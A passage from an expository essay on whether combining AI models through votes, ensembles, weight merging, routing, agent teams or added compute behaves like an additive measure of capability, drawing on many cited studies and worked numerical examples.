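Grouping models before the final vote can also help. *Hidden Clones* (2026) considers voting first within families of related vision-language models and then between families. For example, if seven models are each 60% accurate and five of them always give the same answer, those five decide every single-stage vote, and the panel stays at 60%. Merging the five into one vote first gives the panel three independent voters and raises its accuracy to 64.8%.

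Adding weak members can make a panel less accurate. If two coin-flippers join a model that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. It is right when the model and at least one coin are right (0.9 × 0.75), or when the model is wrong and both coins are right (0.1 × 0.25). The panel is worse than its best member, so positivity fails. Weighting the votes prevents this harm. For independent voters, the best weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. This gives 0 for a coin-flipper, 0.41 for a 60% model and 2.20 for a 90% model. But five 60% models have a combined weight of only 2.03, so they cannot outvote the 90% model. Adding them changes no answer, and positivity still fails.

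Copies of one model don't behave like Condorcet's voters either. If the model always gives the same answer, copies add nothing. If its answers vary, a vote among many copies settles on its most common answer to each question, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions in a two-option test and 30% of the time on the rest. One copy scores 60%, three copies voting together score 59.4%, and the score approaches 50% as more copies are added. The theorem applies to the chance of success on one question, but a benchmark score is an average of many such chances.

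### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies make many of the same errors, which limits the benefit of having them vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that voting may help less as models improve.

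A formula from survey statistics turns such overlap into a number of voters. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes, and however many similar models joined, the total would never pass about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority was right 72% of the time, against a prediction of about 94% for independent voters with the same error patterns. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap.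 The correct answer in these tests was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Legal questions with documented answers produce much the same result. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model comfortably beat the majority vote.

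| Test | Voters | Best single model | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Likeliest explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Repeated answers from a single model have the same weakness. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a mathematics competition for AI systems, uses the formula above to count eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3 as 2.6 votes. It rejects the remedy of giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy.

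Correlation also puts a ceiling on the panel's accuracy. In the model behind a proof in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each answer depends on a normally distributed score, part of which all the voters share. If ρ is the correlation between two voters' scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy of an unlimited panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

For voters that are each right 60% of the time and ρ = 0.5, this gives 64.0%. An unlimited number of such voters is slightly less accurate than three independent ones and never matches a single model that is right 65% of the time, so the Archimedean condition fails.

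Monotonicity fails too. Suppose that, out of six tasks, model A solves tasks 1 to 4, B solves 3 to 6, and C solves 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each model solves four tasks, but a majority vote gets all six right because two models solve each task. If C is replaced with a better model, D, which solves tasks 1 to 5, the majority gets only five right because only B solves task 6. No number assigned to C and D separately can predict this drop, because it depends on which tasks the other models get wrong.

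### Averages

The simplest way to average two models, A and B, is to assign each query to one of them by flipping a fair coin. The expected score is then halfway between their scores, and a biased coin can produce any point on the line between them. *RouterBench* (2024), an early benchmark for systems that choose between models, uses such random mixtures as a baseline.

Choosing by coin toss between a model and its own copy gives the same performance as the model alone, so the operation is idempotent. It can still be used to compare differences between models. If model C scores the same as a coin toss between models A and B, then C is halfway between them. Scores of 20, 50 and 80 for A, C and B fit this, and so do 120, 150 and 180, but C's score is 2.5 times A's in the first set and 1.25 times A's in the second. Mixing therefore doesn't determine where zero lies, and it supports an interval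 scale at most.

Averaging the models' predictions can do better than the coin. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its *loss* on a text, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually follow, so lower is better. Suppose that at two places in a text, with two possible tokens each, A gives the correct token 90% at the first and 10% at the second, while B does the reverse. Each has a loss of 1.20. Averaging their predictions gives the correct token 50% both times, for a loss of 0.69.

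Researchers usually average the *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each token, taking the square root, and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. If Z is the sum before rescaling, the loss at that place is

(loss of A + loss of B)/2 + ln Z.

Z is 1 when the two predictions are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so ln Z is never positive. The combined model is therefore at least as good as the average of its members, and any advantage over that average comes entirely from their disagreement. It can still be worse than the better member, so positivity fails here as it does for votes. For example, if there are two possible tokens and A gives the correct one a probability of 90% while B gives it 50%, the combination gives it 75%.

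Models trained on the same text from different random starting points make somewhat different predictions, and some of that variation is useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined such models into a group, called an *ensemble*, using models of 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens of web text. As they added members, the ensemble's loss fell towards a floor of 3.34, and the distance above the floor was roughly proportional to 1/K for K members. They estimated that a single model's loss would not fall below 3.43 however large the model became, while an ensemble of just three small models already had a lower loss than that.

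Monotonicity also fails in the same experiments, because a model that is worse alone can be a better member of a large ensemble. The training settings that produced the best single model did not produce the best large ensemble. Members trained with more passes over the data and less protection against overfitting worked better in large ensembles and lowered the floor to 3.27.

The 1/K pattern has a simple explanation, at least for squared errors. Let S be the average squared error of one member and X the average product of two members' errors on the same input. Squaring the average of K errors gives K terms of size S and K(K − 1) terms of size X, all divided by K². The ensemble's error is therefore

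X + (S − X)/K.

Adding members reduces S − X, the part of the error that differs between members, but not X, the part they share. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) uses this equation to work out how long to train each member. In its language-model experiments, four models together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, with equal training compute.

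If the loss of an ensemble of K models is a/K above the floor, the reciprocal of that distance, K/a, grows by the same amount with each new member, so it adds much as conductances do when resistors are in parallel. But this scale is measured from the floor, which depends on the training recipe and was 3.34 for one recipe and 3.27 for another. No number of members from either recipe matches a single model with a loss of 3.25, so the scale works for counting members of one family but not for placing other models among them.

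Later experiments support this. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve in which an ensemble of M models achieves (1 − 1/M)^μ of the largest possible gain. A simple variance argument suggests that μ is close to 1, in which case two members would give half the possible gain, four would give three quarters and ten would give 90%. The fit was much worse when they treated M models of N parameters as one model of M × N parameters. A larger model overfits sooner, whereas extra members usually reduce overfitting.

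Whether better members lower the floor depends on how they were improved. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), adding rephrased versions of the training text lowered the floor by at least 0.12. Self-distillation, which trains a new model on the output of an earlier one of the same design, did not lower it, although Kim and colleagues' pre-training experiments had shown that it improves a single model.

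Shared error also limits the averaging of numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth 1.65 independent ones.

### Merged weights

Instead of combining answers, one can combine the models themselves. A language model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) starts from a base model with weights θ and trains a copy of it on some task. The change in the weights, τ, is the *task vector*. Adding two task vectors to the base gives a new model with weights

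θ + τ₁ + τ₂,

which can often do both tasks.

Task vectors are the only quantities in this field that add exactly, in any order and any grouping. But they are changes in a model's weights, and doubling the change doesn't necessarily double the model's skill. Adding them also requires models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same base model, so most pairs of models can't be combined this way.

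Even suitable pairs of models can interfere with each other. If one specialist raises a weight by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, averaging the changes cancels them. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics specialist and a code specialist from the Qwen2.5 family. Their six-task average covers school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

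| Model | Six-task average | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 61.5 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Code specialist | 64.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain merge | 49.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Merge with repair | 67.8 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

The plain merge is worse than both specialists on every task in the table, including each one's own subject, so positivity fails. The repair averages the task vectors and then discards small changes, with a higher cut-off where the specialists disagree more. The repaired model has the best six-task average, but each specialist still beats it in that specialist's own subject. Across the five worst cases that Lee and colleagues repaired, the repaired models were about as good as the base model, so much of the recovered score may come from undoing the specialists' training.

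Seven of the 22 merges examined fell far below the base model. Further training could turn a harmless merge into a destructive one. In one case, two specialists were trained, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. More training at a higher learning rate improved both in their own fields, but the plain merge of the two then collapsed. This violates monotonicity, which requires that improving the parts not make the whole worse. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) isolates the same problem by keeping one expert fixed and adding other task vectors to it, which can degrade the expert's performance.

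Results look much smoother on average. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from bases of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and specialists in nine subjects. For a base of a given size, the average loss after merging k specialists closely followed

floor + A/(k + b),

where A and b are constants. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six specialists. The cause resembles that of the 1/K pattern in ensembles, since averaging k task vectors shrinks their random differences in proportion to 1/k. A larger base model lowers the floor, but extra specialists only bring the loss closer to it, so the Archimedean condition fails again.

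The smooth curve and the collapses are compatible, because a law for the average set of specialists doesn't predict how a particular pair will merge. Wang and colleagues averaged over many possible sets, and they had trained most of the specialists with identical settings. Lee and colleagues found seven destructive merges, six of which combined specialists that other developers had released and that shared no training recipe.

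### Routing and the union of solved tasks

A *router* reads each task and sends it to one model. Suppose model A solves 40 of 100 tasks and model B solves 30, including 10 that A also solves. A perfect router solves every task that either model can solve, for a total of 40 + 30 − 10 = 60. Five other tasks might need skills from both models, such as reading a Japanese contract and writing a program that applies its terms. The router fails on these because it sends the whole task to one model. If the models could exchange messages, they might solve these five too, for a total of 65.

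When models are combined, the sets of tasks they solve are the closest analogue to rods laid end to end. Narens and Luce treat the union of two mutually exclusive events as a concatenation. Two sets of tasks with no task in common can be joined in the same way, and their counts add. If model A solved only mathematics problems and model B only translations, a perfectly routed pair would solve as many tasks as the sum of the two models' totals.

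But models' abilities overlap, so the operation breaks most of the conditions. Adding a second copy of A, or any model that solves only tasks A already solves, doesn't increase the total, so positivity fails. Any number of copies of A still solve only A's 40 tasks, so the Archimedean condition fails. Monotonicity fails if a third model C solves 35 tasks, 30 of them shared with A. C solves more tasks than B, but A and C together solve 45, while A and B together solve 60. Only associativity still holds, because the union of several sets doesn't depend on how they are grouped.

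Strong models can solve almost exactly the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, drew 30 answers from each of three models to each of 500 mathematics problems. The best single model was right 96.1% of the time. Choosing the most reliable model for each problem would raise this to 97.4%, and calling all three and counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct would raise it to 98.0%. Three calls to the best model did practically as well as one call to each of the three. In an earlier study of the same problems with 11 small models, accepting any correct answer added 3.5 points over choosing the best model for each problem, compared with 0.6 here. The comparison is imperfect because the settings also changed, and a model that already scores 96% leaves others little to add.

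The potential gain looks much larger on harder mixtures of tasks. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) collects results from 33 models on 21 datasets, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes the benchmark's averages for routers that ignore cost.

| Who answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| A model chosen at random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC, one of the routers | 61.3 |
| The best single model, every time | 68.0 |
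| The best router | 71.9 |
| Any model that got it right | 91.6 |

RouterDC did worse than using the best model for everything, so a real router can violate positivity by performing worse than one of its models alone. The best router closed only about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the union of tasks the models solved. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that many of the 21 routing methods it tested levelled off at similar accuracies, far below the union. Its explanation is that a router has to predict from the question alone which model will succeed.

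Part of that distance may be luck. Crediting a group whenever any recorded answer is correct counts lucky answers as well as skill, and Chen found that the total for three models could vary from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which answer was kept from each model. Luck matters much more in multiple-choice tests, where models can guess. In the Colombian law test, 98.4% of the questions received a correct answer from at least one of the 15 models. Each question had four options, so 15 independent random guessers would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% is therefore almost no evidence that the models know different parts of the law.

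### Which tasks to count

Like any benchmark total, a count of solved tasks depends on which tasks the test's makers include, and their choice can reverse the order of two models. In the earlier example, A solves 40 tasks and B solves 30. If the makers add 50 more tasks of the kind that only B can solve, B's total rises from three quarters of A's to twice A's.

Easy questions can shrink the ratio between two models' scores, as the law test shows. The best model answered 276 of the 305 questions correctly and the weakest 176, a ratio of 1.6. All 15 models answered the same 95 questions correctly. Without those questions, the scores are 181 and 81, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio also depends on the mix of subjects. The models averaged 81% on the 23 labour law questions and 71% on the 53 administrative law questions. Manrique and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed largely the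 same from one area of law to another, so the ranking depends much less on the choice of questions than the ratios do.

Counting gives every task a weight of one, but any other positive weights would also add over sets with no task in common. Probabilities are less arbitrary because people can judge which of two events is likelier before assigning any numbers, and those judgments constrain the numbers. Doing the same for tasks would require a way to judge which of two sets of tasks takes more capability without counting them first. Money can supply weights for a particular purpose. A company that weights tasks by what it pays for them gets totals that add in dollars, but another company with different prices will get a different ratio for the same two models.

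## Copies that divide the work

A router gives each task to a single model, so two identical models behind a router can't solve any task that one couldn't. Copies can still help by splitting a task between them. Several coding products now let a main *agent* (a language model that takes actions such as running programs) hand parts of a job to copies of itself and combine their results.

Copies add *throughput*, the amount of work a team finishes per hour. If one copy processes 60 invoices an hour, two copies with separate piles process 120. When the work is all of one kind and comes in independent pieces, throughput meets all six conditions on the checklist, and "B is twice A" means that B finishes as much per hour as two copies of A.

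But that ratio holds only for one kind of work. Suppose B processes 120 invoices an hour to A's 60, and drafts 15 contracts a day to A's 10. B then does the work of two copies of A on invoices, but only one and a half on contracts. A common scale would require every rate to be a number for the model times a number for the kind of work, which is the same factoring condition that came up with repeated attempts. If A can't draft a contract at all, a thousand copies of A working separately can't either. People who call a model more capable often mean that it can do harder tasks, which throughput doesn't measure.

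### Sums, best members and weakest links

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the group's result depends on what each member can do. On an *additive* task, such as shovelling snow, the result is the sum of what the members do. On a *disjunctive* task, such as solving a riddle, the group does as well as its best member, provided the others recognise the right answer. On a *conjunctive* task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, the group does as well as its worst member. If three members would score 3, 5 and 8 alone, the group scores 16 on an additive task, 8 on a disjunctive task and 3 on a conjunctive task.

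Only the sum of the members' scores behaves like the length of rods laid end to end. The best member's score behaves like the length of rods tied in a bundle, where adding a second copy of a rod changes nothing. A second copy doesn't change the worst member's score either, and any new member can only lower that score or leave it unchanged.

Steiner also distinguished tasks that a group can divide from those it can't, but a single project can shift from one kind to the other. In early 2026 Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each copy picked a different one to fix. Then the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which amounted to one giant task.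 Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and the rest with the new one, so that each copy could look for bugs in different files.

The difficulty of what the project could build seems to have depended more on the model than on the number of copies. Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same challenge. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini describes no run in which a single copy of Opus 4.6 worked for as long as the 16 did together, so it is unclear how much of the result needed a team.

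### Steps that have to wait

Even a job that divides well usually has some steps that must wait for others. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out how much this limits parallel machines. If a fraction s of the job is serial, n copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 20% of the job is serial, two copies work 1.67 times as fast as one, ten copies 3.57 times and a thousand copies 4.98 times. No number of copies can work 5 times as fast, because the serial fifth takes as long as before. A model that works six times as fast as a single copy therefore beats any number of copies on this job, which violates the Archimedean condition.

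The ceiling applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, noted that people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs. Suppose a team works for an hour, spending 12 minutes on serial steps and 48 on work that all the copies do at once. Ten copies then finish 12 + 480 = 492 minutes' worth of work, 8.2 times what one copy finishes, and each further copy adds 48 minutes' worth. Throughput can therefore keep growing as the job expands, but the time to finish any given job can't fall below the time its serial steps take.

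Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's formula on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, assigned in advance to limit coordination problems. In the most parallel version 18 tasks were independent, and in the most serial version 16 depended on one another. Adding agents barely sped up the serial version. On the parallel version the speed-up averaged 2.19 times, significantly below Amdahl's limits, which run from 1.82 for two agents to 3.57 for five. Most of the shortfall came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

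### Getting in each other's way

Amdahl's formula optimistically assumes that workers don't reduce each other's output. The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann provided the classic evidence on people by measuring how hard groups pulled on a rope. These are the figures usually quoted from the 1913 publication, with one person pulling alone counted as 1.

| People pulling | Average pull per person | Total pull |
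|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 3.08 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 3.92 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 3.92 |

The eighth person adds nothing, so positivity fails even on a task that looks purely additive. The forces on the rope still add, but each person's pull changes in strength and timing.

Software agents working together can lose a much larger share of their output than people pulling on a rope. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin at the software company Cursor, describes agents that coordinated through a shared file, locking each task before they started on it. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Even without the locks, with no agent in charge, they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

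Cursor then split the roles, with planners that create tasks and workers that only carry them out. Hundreds of workers could run at once, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. The new arrangement evidently helped a team that had stopped gaining from new members. Lin doesn't compare the output of a hundred workers with that of fifty, so we can't tell whether doubling the workers doubled the output.

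Talking can also make copies redundant. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let up to 30 copies of a small model read one another's answers and revise their own. They estimated the effective team size by building on the same survey formula that gave about two votes for nine correlated judges. If the correlation between agents falls with team size N as c/N^β, the effective size grows roughly like N^β/c for β between 0 and 1, and levels off at 1/c when β is 0. With full debate, β was about 0 on all three sets of questions, and the effective size levelled off at 1.2, 1.2 and 1.8 agents. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies that revised without seeing one another's answers reached an effective size of about 6.

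These numbers measure how varied the answers are, and a team that converges on the right answer also loses variety. Accuracy improved by up to 18 points when each copy reconsidered its own answer without debate, and debate changed that gain by at most three points.

### One agent against a team

The broadest comparison of teams with single agents is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who released it in December 2025 and later revised it. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in five arrangements:

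- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs a program simply strings together;
- a centralised team, in which one agent assigns and checks the work;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate;
- a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised teams.

Anthropic retired one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which leaves 260 configurations. All arrangements had the same tools and prompts and a matched reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. The team columns below give the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

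| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

Teams changed performance by −0.3% on average, but the effect differed enormously between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In the planning benchmark, agents make items in the game Minecraft, and a simple task takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials, and craft the item. Teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could see both, and then used their budget on messages.

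Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table mostly fits this, but office tasks are an exception, since a single agent succeeds 62.9% of the time and the decentralised team still does better. The threshold is also less precise than it sounds, because it comes from a regression in which the estimated effect of team size, one of the two numbers used to calculate the threshold, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

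Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 in centralised teams, where one agent checks the others' work. These factors come from the agents' working records and measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The failure rate on whole tasks rose by a factor of only 1.18, from 53.4% for single agents to 63.0% for independent ones.

These results bear only indirectly on positivity, which compares a joined object with its own parts. The experiment compares a team with a single agent on the same total budget, which is like sawing a rod into pieces, joining them again and comparing the result with the uncut rod. A planning team that does 70% worse than one agent with the whole budget might still beat one of its members working alone on a member's share.

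The condition also fails in experiments that let the total budget grow with the team, which test it more fairly. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as agents join. On logic tasks, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight, even though token use grew with the square of the number of agents. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), a team of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook a team of seven after about five research tasks. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with divided roles had two to three times the computation of a single agent, and both succeeded 73.9% of the time.

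Monotonicity, the requirement that improving a part improves the whole, also looks doubtful. Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark. When Anthropic's stronger model did the work, a centralised team scored 42% with a weak model in charge and 32% with the strong one in charge, so the better coordinator apparently made the team worse. However, the ten-point gap could be luck, because each configuration was tested on at most 100 questions, and centralised teams of OpenAI or Google models did worse when mixed.

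Researchers disagree about how to match budgets. Tran and Kiela found that single agents match or beat debating teams regardless of how well the single agents do initially. *PACE* (2026) traces their disagreement with Kim and colleagues to differences in the tasks and in how budgets were matched. Kim and colleagues used tasks that require tools and matched the number of steps, while Tran and Kiela used questions that require combining several facts and matched the number of thinking tokens. With only 100 thinking tokens, teams led by 7.7 points, but neither side had enough tokens to finish reasoning. Single agents led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points at 1,000 tokens or more.

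### Teams of a hundred

Larger teams of newer models have had better results, up to a point. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on a 27-billion-parameter model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, from speeding up chip code to writing formal proofs. Team members shared a forum and had no manager. On a machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten agents working alone scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0, so the team did better than Steiner's disjunctive rule predicts. The same pattern appeared in eight of the 12 tasks.

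The difference was largest on tasks where single agents rarely made progress. On a task that involves turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. So sharing discoveries can let copies do harder tasks than they could do separately, except by luck.

The gains don't continue as the team grows. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, scores fell between 64 and 100 agents, even though each added agent brought its own 12 hours. If each result were a coin toss, all four scores would fall one time in 16. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on these tasks, and on two of them the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. The combined capability of 100 copies therefore depends on how they are organised, as well as on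 their number.

The same experiments compare many weak agents with a few strong ones. A team of ten costs about as much as one or two agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. On the proof task, one GPT-5.6 agent beat one team, but Wang and colleagues could run eight teams for the price of five GPT-5.6 agents. The best score was then 52.0 among the teams and 47.9 among the GPT-5.6 agents. When spending was equal in this way, the teams won on four of eight tasks. The number of weak agents needed to match a strong one therefore depends on the task, as the ratio between A and B did for invoices and contracts.

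A better model can also do alone what an older one needed a team for. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild whole programs and counted how many hidden tests the results passed. On randomly chosen programs, helpers added about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On one hard program, a database tool, the effect was much bigger:

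| Who did the work | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with helpers | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, told to study the original program first | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 88% |

One sentence of advice raised the score nearly as much as the helpers did, which suggests that the helpers had contributed mainly by doing more checking. The newer model already spent longer checking its work, and helpers raised its score by only two points.

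### More researchers or better ones

How well quantity substitutes for quality matters most in forecasts of what happens when AI systems do AI research, because a company could then run an enormous number of automated researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that standard growth models assume each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so that n times as many researchers make progress n^γ times as fast. Forecasters of AI-driven research have used values of about 0.7 for γ, with 0.4 representing a harsh penalty for working in parallel.

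| Exponent γ | Twice as many | 50 times as many | A million times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times as fast | 4.8 | 251 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 15.5 | 15,849 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1,000,000 |

Combining researchers can still be additive when the exponent γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, n researchers make progress √n times as fast as one, just as n one-metre rods joined at right angles span √n metres. Any positive exponent meets the conditions, and raising the pace of progress to the power 1/γ gives a quantity that adds. The Archimedean condition also holds, so in these models enough mediocre researchers can reach any pace.

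Trammell finds it implausible that any number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in turn. Some steps in an experiment can't start until earlier ones finish. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, since a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Copies of one model are especially prone to duplication because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. On this view, a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and only better tools for dividing and recombining work can raise that limit.

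Copies of a model may, however, be much easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Developers could also train copies to think differently from one another. Automated researchers may run faster as well as in greater numbers. With an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers helps less than making each worker five times as fast, whereas workers who think 50 times as fast avoid this penalty, at least until they have to wait for an experiment. Trammell accepts that automation would probably still produce a technological explosion, but argues that its timing depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If the ceiling keeps pace with the number of researchers, the standard forecast holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion comes later or growth never accelerates without limit.

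Putting better researchers on the same scale takes a further assumption. Suppose that tripling a staff of average researchers speeds up progress 1.5 times, and so does making them all one standard deviation better. A modeller can then treat each standard deviation of improvement as a tripling of staff, and keep doing so past the human range. On this scale, a staff good enough to speed up progress tenfold counts as an average staff about 510 times as large.

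Few people believe that literally, and some who use the method concede that no number of average researchers could match a genius on certain problems. They argue that the method makes two unrealistic assumptions that roughly cancel. It converts quality into numbers, and it assumes that adding researchers helps without limit. If most of the imaginary extra researchers stand for higher quality, and higher quality does keep helping without limit, the forecast may be about right. Critics answer that nobody has data on researchers far better than the best humans. Such a researcher might easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before it. Each further step in quality would then be worth more than the last, and the fixed exchange rate would understate its value.

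Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find the size at which extra agents stop helping. The tests by Wang and colleagues come close to this experiment, and their single teams stopped improving before they reached 100 agents. But those teams all used the same kind of forum, and Cursor's agents stalled at twenty but worked in the hundreds after they were reorganised. Trammell's experiment would also have to measure how far better coordination raises the limit, and what resources that coordination requires.

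## Adding compute

Running more copies is only one way to use *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out. A developer can also use it to train a larger model or to let one model work longer on each answer. Compute is an attractive basis for a scale of capability because amounts of it can be added. Two training runs of 10²⁴ operations each take 2 × 10²⁴ operations in total, and the order and grouping of runs make no difference to the total. Amounts of compute meet all six conditions on the checklist.

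Two compute budgets can be added together only before training starts. Once each has been spent on a separate model, nobody can combine the two models into the one that the joint budget would have trained. Merging their weights or averaging their predictions produces something different.

One could still define A ∘ B as the model that a fixed training recipe produces from the combined compute budgets of A and B, and an engineer could train that model. If the recipe's results keep improving with compute, the operation satisfies every condition, and Hölder's theorem supplies a ratio scale. But that scale measures only training compute, so "B is twice A" means only that B took twice as much compute to train. The weights of A and B are not used to make A ∘ B. The ages of trees add in the same way, and older oaks tend to be taller, but a forty-year-old oak need not be twice as tall as a twenty-year-old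 one.

For a score to add whenever developers pool their compute, it would have to be proportional to compute, so its graph would be a straight line through zero. But measured benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, follows a curve that flattens steadily.

### What a doubling buys

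Researchers call the formula for that curve a *scaling law*. The standard version, which *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits to the best result at each level of compute, is

loss = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is training compute. E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however much compute one adds, because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the *reducible loss*. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

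With α = 0.05, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by 3.4%, to 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966 of its previous value. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

Recent work finds larger exponents, though they vary a good deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. It compares this with 0.092 to 0.106 in a similar experiment and 0.154 in the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which used different text and split it into tokens differently.

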